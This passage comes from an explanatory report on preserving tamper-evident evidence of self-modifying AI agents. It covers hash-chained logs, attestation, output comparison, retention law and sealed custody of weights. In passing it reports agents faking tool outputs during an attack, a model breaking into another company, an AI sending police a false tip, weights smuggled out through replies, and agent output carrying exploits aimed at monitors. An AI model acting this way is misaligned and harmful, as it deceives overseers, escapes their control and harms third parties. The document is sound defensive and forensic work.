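To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the shop gives the auditor the entry along with h₁ and H(h₃, h₄). The auditor computes h₂ from the entry, uses the three hashes to calculate the root, and compares the result with the root the shop lodged. For a day's 20,000 entries, the proof needs 15 hashes, or 480 bytes, and the auditor reads only one customer's entry.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine the two structures. They chain the entries, build a tree over each batch and then chain the batches:

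Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root of batch t, and ‖ means that the two hashes are joined end to end. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next batch refers to a hash that no longer matches anything. The recorder stores the text of each event separately, encrypted under its own key, so a company can decrypt three events out of a thousand for an auditor. In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork (two conflicting versions of the log) with no false alarms.

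The outside party can be a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time to prove that the record existed by then. But the company keeps the signed timestamp and can throw it away along with the record. A public transparency log is harder to evade because anyone can see that an entry exists. Independent witnesses can also co-sign the log so that its operator cannot show different versions to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues write their hashes to a public blockchain, but they think this is justified mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party. If a company runs its own append-only log instead, others still have to trust it, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

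How often the shop lodges a hash determines how long a forger has to alter the log. An employee who wants to rewrite the refund of 11:42 has more than 12 hours if the shop lodges a hash at midnight, but only 18 minutes if it lodges one every hour on the hour. The outsider holds only the hash, so if the shop loses the log, the investigators will know that a record is missing but not what was in it.

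### False entries and missing ones

A hash chain protects false log entries from alteration just as it protects true ones. If the agent logs that the customer sent a photo when she did not, the entry will still pass the chain's integrity check. The tool outputs that agents faked during the Hugging Face attack would have passed it too.

A valid chain also does not show that the log is complete, because an unrecorded event leaves no broken link. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) argue that incompleteness is the more serious weakness when the agents under investigation produce the record themselves.

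If the support agent's own program writes the log, an attacker who takes control of the agent with a malicious message can also take control of the log. The shop should instead run a separate logging program, preferably on another machine, that the agent must go through to call the model, use a tool or save a note. This program should write the log to storage the agent cannot change and keep the signing key where the agent cannot read it.

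*HANSARD* proposes recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegated tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries. If the memory recorder goes from 411 to 413, an entry is missing, and the gap is visible as soon as 413 arrives. The numbering cannot reveal activity that bypasses the recorders. A dishonest company that controls all five recorders could also renumber the entries, and Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that only records from other organisations can expose this. Their architecture is so far a proposal.

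Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that those other organisations keep the records. When the support agent requests a refund, the payment service signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log. Nobody at the shop can forge the receipt. But an action that involves no outside service produces no receipt, so the method would miss most of the agent's edits to its own notes and skills. A service could also collude with the shop, and Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

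### NovaFabric

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a working recorder for agents and labels each part by how finished it is. The open-source software, at version 0.107 in October 2026, saves a run as a folder of files containing the model calls, tool calls and details of the environment. When the run ends, the software removes credentials that match known patterns, though it misses passwords and some other kinds, then hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. The operator can then choose to seal the manifest with a signature, a timestamp from an outside authority and an entry in a Merkle log.

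| Part of NovaFabric | Status according to its author |
|---|---|
| Signature with a local key, outside timestamp and Merkle log | Works today |
| Proxies that record model and tool calls from outside the agent's program | Works today |
| Write-once storage | Works today |
| Independent witnesses who co-sign the log | Experimental |
| Signing keys held by a cloud provider | Experimental |
| A rating of how firmly a key is tied to a known identity | Experimental |
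| Lodging the ledger's hashes with an outside anchor | Planned |
| A mode that aborts a run it cannot seal | Planned |
| Signing keys in dedicated security hardware | Future design, with no code yet |

The parts that would protect investigators from a dishonest operator are mostly in the lower half of the table. Capture is also weak because, in the standard arrangement, the agent's program can write to the folder that becomes the record, and the software hashes the files only after that program has finished. The software removes planted links and special files and marks the run as tampered with. But if the agent had edited an ordinary file before the run ended, the software would apparently hash and seal the edited version. The shop would do better to use the outside proxies.

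A September evaluation of an earlier release, published under the same short title, found that the software rejected all three kinds of tampering tested: changing a field, removing the seal and altering the timestamp. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also found that an earlier build had recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals in any real run, though it appeared to work normally. After repairs, records contained on average 65% of the types of evidence each scenario called for, partly because NovaFabric could not record some of them.

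The verification software can also be wrong. Before version 0.107, one of NovaFabric's checking routes reported tampered evidence bundles as valid. The shop's investigators should therefore use a second, independently written checker, but nobody had yet tested NovaFabric's bundles with one. According to the September evaluation, even a perfect checker cannot help if the holder of the signing key signs a false record.

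### Signing the copy

The shop can sign the manifest of each state so that investigators can check their copy. The investigators hash the files they receive, compare the hashes with those in the manifest, and verify the signature with the shop's public key. Model signing applies the same method to published models, so anyone who downloads the weights can confirm that they match the files the publisher signed. Sigstore, a signing system from the software industry, ties each signature to a login identity and records it in a public log, so signers don't need to guard a permanent key.

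If the shop signs an adapter on day 46, the signature proves only that nobody has changed the file since then. The shop should sign each adapter when it goes live, store the manifest's hash outside the company, and include that hash in the log entry for every reply.

A dishonest shop could still sign one adapter and serve another. The signature identifies only the files, so investigators have to take the shop's word that those files produced the refund.

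### Attesting what the machine loaded

Hardware attestation replaces some of that trust in the shop with trust in a chip maker. The maker puts a private key inside a processor, where software should not be able to read it. A check then works like this:

1. An outside monitor sends the machine a random number, so that the machine cannot reuse an old answer.
2. The processor hashes the software as it starts. That software includes a loader, which hashes the base weights and adapter before using them.
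3. The processor signs all the hashes together with the random number.
4. The monitor checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the signed manifest.

The monitor has to collect and keep the chip's attestation report while the version is in service, because a chip can't attest on day 46 to what it loaded on day 40. Each nightly adapter needs its own report. Notes change too often for this, so the shop would instead attest the program that records each change to them.

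The monitor must still trust that nobody has extracted the key from the chip and that the loader serves the same weights it hashes. The shop could also pass the check on one machine and answer customers from another. To prevent that, the attested machine can create a key that never leaves it and use it to sign every reply.

NovaFabric does not attest the machine it records on. Attesting GPU work can rule out GPU checkpointing, but the shop does not need checkpointing as long as it saves its weights as files.

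### Comparing outputs

An outsider who cannot inspect the machine can still compare two models' outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for customers who rent a model and want to know whether the provider is serving the version it advertises. The customer sends the same prompts to the rented service and to a trusted reference copy, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

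The test scores two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then combines three averages, where p and p′ are replies from the reference, q and q′ are replies from the service, and k is the score:

D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If replies from different sources also match at 12, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To judge whether a D of 6 could be due to chance, the customer can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often D is at least that large.

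With 25 prompts, ten replies to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services as different from the weights Meta had released. It also detected extra training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests the test might distinguish one night's adapter from another, though the shop's training may change the model less than the training in these trials did. The test was much weaker at detecting a small reduction in numerical precision.

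More recently, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove that a reseller serves the official model, because it covers only the sampled prompts.

That warning matters for rare faults. If one adapter issues a wrong refund in 2% of tries and another in 0.1%, ten replies from each will probably contain no wrong refunds. The test may still detect other differences between the adapters, but it could miss a narrow change.

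On day 46, the investigators also cannot sample the live agent as it was on day 40. An outside monitor would have to collect replies every day and keep them for comparison with any copy the shop later produced. The test messages should resemble customers' messages, or a dishonest shop could answer them with a different model. After the replies arrive, the monitor can tell the shop which messages were tests so that the shop can keep them out of that night's training. Any notes the agent has already made about them are harder to undo.

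### Checking the replies customers received

The shop's log already contains thousands of replies from day 40, and newer methods can check individual replies against a set of weights. Requiring an exact match would reject genuine copies, because small rounding differences can change a reply. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) identified the legitimate sources of variation and devised two ways to estimate them. They wanted to catch an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out of a company by hiding them in ordinary replies, but they also meant the method to detect anomalous or faulty output. They tested it on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

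In an invented example, the shop logged the random seed, so the verifier can reproduce the random part of each token choice. At one point in the recorded reply, the copy scores "refund" at 8.31 and "photo" at 8.30. If the log has "photo", rounding could explain the difference. If the log has a word that the copy scores at 3.10, rounding almost certainly cannot explain it, and several such words suggest that different weights or a different input produced the reply.

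This method tests the copy against the reply at issue, so it suits an incident better than a general comparison of outputs. It requires the full text sent to the model and a genuine log. A dishonest shop could use the substitute adapter to write new replies and put them in the log. A hash lodged on day 40 would expose that, and the customer's own copy of the agent's messages might too.

An organization that runs such checks every day needs to allow for false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag a genuine system about 18 times a year. Methods like those in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) aim to control the overall false-alarm rate however often someone checks the results.

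### What verification costs

The measured overhead of protecting the record is small, though companies may still object that checking everything is too expensive. The last column estimates the overhead for the shop, with its 20,000 log entries and 10,000 model calls a day.

| Task | Measured cost | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining and batching entries (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | 1 second and 10 MB a day |
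| Anchoring every 100 entries on a blockchain (same system) | $2.30 per 100,000 events | $0.46 a day |
| Recording model calls (NovaFabric) | About 0.5 milliseconds per call, plus 4.56 seconds per run | 5 seconds a day, plus the fixed cost |
| Checking the whole log (NovaFabric) | 1.2 to 2 seconds per million entries | Under 2 seconds on day 46 |
| Comparing outputs (Gao and colleagues) | Under $1 per audit in 2024 | Under $1 a day for one daily test |

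Bindschaedler and colleagues based the blockchain price on test-network transactions, and market prices vary. The time that recording adds is also uncertain. In the September evaluation of NovaFabric, recording lengthened runs by 3.2% on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −10.5% to +16.9%, so the effect could not be distinguished from ordinary variation between runs.

Verifying replies against the weights requires a GPU large enough for the model. Rinberg and colleagues report that strong protection adds minimal cost for providers. This is plausible partly because a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished reply at once, but must generate a new reply one token at a time.

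The shop would not need to have every reply checked. If it secretly answered 5% of its customers with another adapter, a random sample of 59 replies, about 3% of a day's conversations, would include at least one of those answers 95% of the time. The sample would probably miss a single substituted reply, so after an incident investigators should always check the disputed reply itself.

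## Who keeps the copy, who may run it and for how long

Suppose the shop's investigators have a copy of the agent from day 40 and are satisfied that it is genuine and behaves like the original. They want to keep it runnable until they finish, and perhaps until any lawsuit ends. But the customer who received the €40 asks the shop to delete everything it holds about her, including her messages in the log and in the training data. The shop's security staff would rather not store spare agents, because each one is a working program that can make payments.

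For a €40 refund, the shop can decide in an afternoon who keeps the copy, who may run it and for how long. These decisions are much harder for a model that has broken into another company, like the one OpenAI encrypted and closed to research after the Hugging Face attack. Investigators have good reason to want to run such a model, but so do security staff in making sure nobody can. Most rules so far concern logs and reports, and few mention the model itself.

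### What EU law requires

Many of the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and recognise situations that may lead to a substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). A provider could hardly recognise such situations in a self-modifying system without logging its changes of state. But the article does not mention weights, notes or skill files. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input matched and who checked the result. A provider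 could record all of that and still be unable to rebuild the system.

According to a guide by Flux Point Studios, Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 18 requires them to keep technical documentation for ten years. Neither article requires a runnable copy. The guide also warns that a system often outlives the contract with the vendor that stores its logs.

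The European Commission's *Article 73* comes closest to a rule on pinning. It requires the provider to report a serious incident, investigate it and take corrective action. The provider has up to 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, 10 if somebody died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

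That leaves a gap for systems that alter themselves. The bar applies only to investigations, so a nightly training job could replace the adapter 15 times before the report was due without anyone breaking the rule. The provider also has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their consent. Keeping a sealed copy of the state that caused the harm closes the gap.

The EU postponed many of these duties in 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 18 and 19. These articles will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to those built into regulated products from August 2, 2028.

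Article 73 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as August 2, 2026. But the law firm Pinsent Masons, reporting on the provisional deal, counted incident reporting among the delayed duties. Both may be right in practice, because Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The bar on altering a system may therefore be in force without yet applying to anyone.

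### The October 2026 practices in the United States

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though deployers may use it too.

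Practice 5 covers evidence. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the response practices call for keeping whatever an investigation needs of the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints, environments, sandbox and network logs, and rejected tool calls or other actions. Organisations should also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that let investigators reconstruct the agents' actions and written reasoning. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* specifies that the environments include those for training, evaluation and deployment.

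This goes further than the AI Act because it covers both the weights and what investigators need to run them. It also addresses two weaknesses of the Hugging Face investigation, in which the transcripts lacked timestamps and one of the models involved in the attack did most of the analysis. The agencies recommend that people verify key facts and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them.

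The organisation under investigation decides how much evidence is necessary, and must do so before anyone knows what will matter. National Law Review mentions no minimum retention period and no right for outsiders to run the preserved weights.

The agencies also address security staff's concerns, telling organisations to shut down affected agents and pay particular attention to channels through which someone could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. An organisation can follow all of this advice by making one authorised copy, sealing it and blocking every other route. It will need the evidence again before it restarts its agents, because the agencies suggest replaying the incident to check that stronger controls would have caught it.

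The practices concern "uninstructed" actions, which exclude anything an attacker told the agent to do. If a customer tricked the support agent with a hidden instruction, the refund would not count as a control incident. The shop would have to preserve the evidence either way, because it could not know whether this had happened until it examined that evidence.

State laws have so far focused on reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years, but the law has no similar requirement to keep the model. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety plans and reports, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A US Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers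 to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

### What developers should keep and share

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes between what a developer should put in an incident report and what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report should identify the exact version of the model and system, give settings such as the temperature and random seed, and include only redacted or non-sensitive parts of the activity log. The developer should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions.

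They also recommend a change log for each new version, covering the training data, the feedback, the learning method and any changes to the software around the model. They cite an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together caused the problem. Testing that explanation requires a record of all the changes.

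For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to the model itself, in the version and runtime environment involved in the incident. Investigators could work at the developer's site or through a special interface that exposes some or all of the model's internal workings, with technical support from the developer. They cite the UK and US AI safety institutes' pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 as a precedent.

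These recommendations suit a model with occasional releases better than a self-modifying agent. For the support agent, "the same version" has to mean the same pinned state, because a developer that kept only its numbered releases could grant full access and still be unable to provide the relevant state.

### How long is long enough

Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation requires more time. They would also allow longer periods where an agent can do more damage, for example by spending users' money. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

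Recent incidents have taken longer than 30 days to come to light. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, describes three cases. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* dates the Australian breach to June 18 and the notification to September 10.

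In advice on preparing for AI incidents, Amazon Web Services (2026) recommends checking that retention covers the average time to detect an incident. But many incidents take longer than average. If discovery times follow an exponential distribution with mean τ, the share of incidents discovered within a retention period r is:

P = 1 − e^(−r/τ)

When r equals τ, this is only 63%. The three delays average about 92 days, which gives these figures:

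| Retention period | Where it is used | Incidents discovered in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Anthropic's default in 2025 | 28% |
| 92 days | The average delay itself | 63% |
| Six months | EU minimum for high-risk systems | 86% |
| One year | US federal baseline for retrievable logs | 98% |

The US baseline comes from Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, which adds that agencies should keep logs actively searchable for the first six months. The percentages are illustrative. The TechRadar piece argues for longer retention, so its examples may be unusually slow. OpenAI may also have known about the Australian breach for some time before reporting it.

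Privacy is a better reason than storage costs to delete the shop's nightly adapters after a month, since a full year of them takes up only 146 GB.

### The order to keep deleted chats

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted evidence of users obtaining its articles through ChatGPT, and some of those users might have deleted their chats.

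OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the court order to keep them was far too broad and forced it to break its privacy commitments to users who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. OpenAI put the logs in separate storage that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or business customers whose agreements meant OpenAI stored none of their data.

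In October the court approved the parties' agreement that OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted logs had ended on September 26, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

The order concerned what ChatGPT had written, so it did not require OpenAI to keep any version of the model runnable. But the shop could receive a similar order. If it could offer a sealed copy of the system from day 40 and the log from around the refund, it would have a good argument against keeping every customer's messages indefinitely. That copy would still contain 2 GB of notes on other customers, so the shop would also need to restrict who could read it.

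### Deleting one customer from the weights

If the shop encrypted each log entry under a separate key, it can remove one customer's messages by destroying the keys to that customer's entries. The encrypted text becomes unreadable, but its hash stays the same, so the hash chain remains intact.

An adapter has no entry to delete. In a simplified form, each training step changes the weights θ like this:

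θ ← θ − η · Σ gᵢ(θ)

Here gᵢ is the change computed from conversation i at the current weights, and η sets the step size. One customer's conversation contributes a single term to the sum, but that term can slightly alter all 200 million of the adapter's numbers, and later steps start from the altered numbers.

The shop can't simply subtract her contribution. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 1, and each conversation moves it halfway towards a target. Her conversation has a target of 3, so the weight rises to 2. The next customer's has a target of 0, so it falls to 1. Without her conversation, the weight would have gone from 1 to 0.5. Subtracting the 1 that she added gives 0 instead, because her conversation also doubled the size of the next step.

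The dependable way to remove her influence is to return to the last adapter from before she wrote and repeat each later night's training without her text. By day 46 that means six training runs. Machine unlearning techniques are faster and adjust the finished weights to suppress her influence, but it is hard to prove that they remove all of it.

If the customer first wrote to the shop on day 40, the adapter the agent used to approve her refund contains nothing about her, because the shop had trained it the night before. Investigators can therefore keep it without retaining her data. They still need her message, because they have to repeat it as input in every test. If they are also studying how the agent drifted, they need the adapters from the following nights. Retraining those without her data would produce versions the shop never used, with different hashes and perhaps different behaviour.

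Under European data protection law, a company may refuse a deletion request if it needs the data for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation. The law also provides for restricted processing, in which the company stores the data but may generally use it only for a few purposes, such as legal claims. A sealed copy fits that description well, as long as the shop deletes it when the purpose ends. These grounds don't cover the live agent, so the shop should delete her notes there and leave her conversations out of future training.

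### Where to keep the copy

If only the developer keeps the copy, the weights never have to leave its systems. RAND recommends encrypting weights and restricting access by role and privilege, which a developer can do the same day. But the developer then controls the evidence about its own conduct and can refuse any test it dislikes. Its customers may have no say. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that a vendor's contract may not mention cooperation with forensic investigations. A company that rents its model should therefore negotiate the vendor's cooperation before it needs an investigation.

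Supervised access, which Ezell and colleagues propose, keeps the weights in the same place but lets outsiders test them. The investigators in the Hugging Face case had only some of this access. They worked at OpenAI but had to ask for data and could not run the main model. Such an arrangement also depends on the developer's continued cooperation, unless a contract or law guarantees access.

An outside custodian could keep a sealed copy that the developer cannot withdraw or replace. The logging tool described in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) similarly has an outside witness periodically store the number of records and the latest hash. Brian Kuan, who wrote the tool and hopes to fund his work by selling a witness service, compares this to the rule that an independent auditor must carry out certain security audits. Storing weights carries a greater risk than storing those two numbers,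 because weights are worth stealing. If each site has a 1% chance of a theft in any year, the chance of at least one theft across three sites over five years is about 14%.

Government bodies can compel cooperation, and some already have staff who test dangerous models. The AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus has expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office. But a government that holds a model capable of breaking into other companies' computers may be tempted to use it. The copy may also contain private conversations that the police would otherwise need a warrant to read. And a company that operates in 30 countries cannot hand its weights to all their governments.

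The choice is less stark if no single party can open the copy. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a key so that any two of three holders can reconstruct it. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one point on it:

| Holder | Point |
|---|---|
| Developer | (1, 10) |
| Custodian | (2, 13) |
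| Regulator | (3, 16) |

Any two points determine the line and the key. In the real scheme, which uses a different kind of arithmetic and much larger numbers, one point reveals nothing about the key. The custodian and the regulator could open the copy together if the developer refused, but neither could open it alone. At least two sites should store the encrypted file, since a single keeper could destroy it. The developer must also delete or seal its own working copies, or it could still run the model at any time.

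Splitting the key makes sense for a model that its developer considers too dangerous to run, but it would be excessive for the shop's agent. The shop can keep the copy itself, store the hash of the copy's signed manifest outside the company and promise investigators supervised access.

### Running a restricted model in a closed environment

Once two holders reconstruct the key, anyone who can read the decrypted weights could copy them. The holders should therefore release the key only to a prepared machine:

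1. The operator disconnects the machine from every outside network and installs the pinned model, its harness and simulated tools.
2. The machine attests what software it has loaded, and the holders compare the result with the signed manifest before they release their parts of the key.
3. Investigators submit their tests on removable storage and watch the runs from inside the room.
4. A person from each side checks the results before anything leaves.
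5. The operator erases the machine, and the holders keep a log of every run.

Some processors can encrypt memory while it is in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes a standard for recording what an AI agent ran and under which policies. The standard uses an AMD technology that prevents a host machine's administrators from reading its virtual machines' memory. In a closed environment, this could keep the weights from the facility's staff, and could keep the investigators' tests from the developer, which might otherwise train later models on them. A model running on GPUs would need similar protection for the GPU memory.

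A limit on output makes theft slower still. If investigators run 299 tests and each produces 5 KB of text, the results come to 1.5 MB, which fits within a limit of 10 MB a day. At that limit, removing 140 GB of weights would take 38 years, even if all the output were stolen weights. A 0.4 GB adapter would take only 40 days, so small parts need a lower limit or a shorter visit.

The output can also be dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software may write a working attack in the middle of an answer, and the October practices warn that an agent's output may contain exploits aimed at the systems monitoring it. Reviewers should read the output on a machine that cannot execute it, and release counts and short extracts instead of full transcripts wherever those are enough to answer the question.
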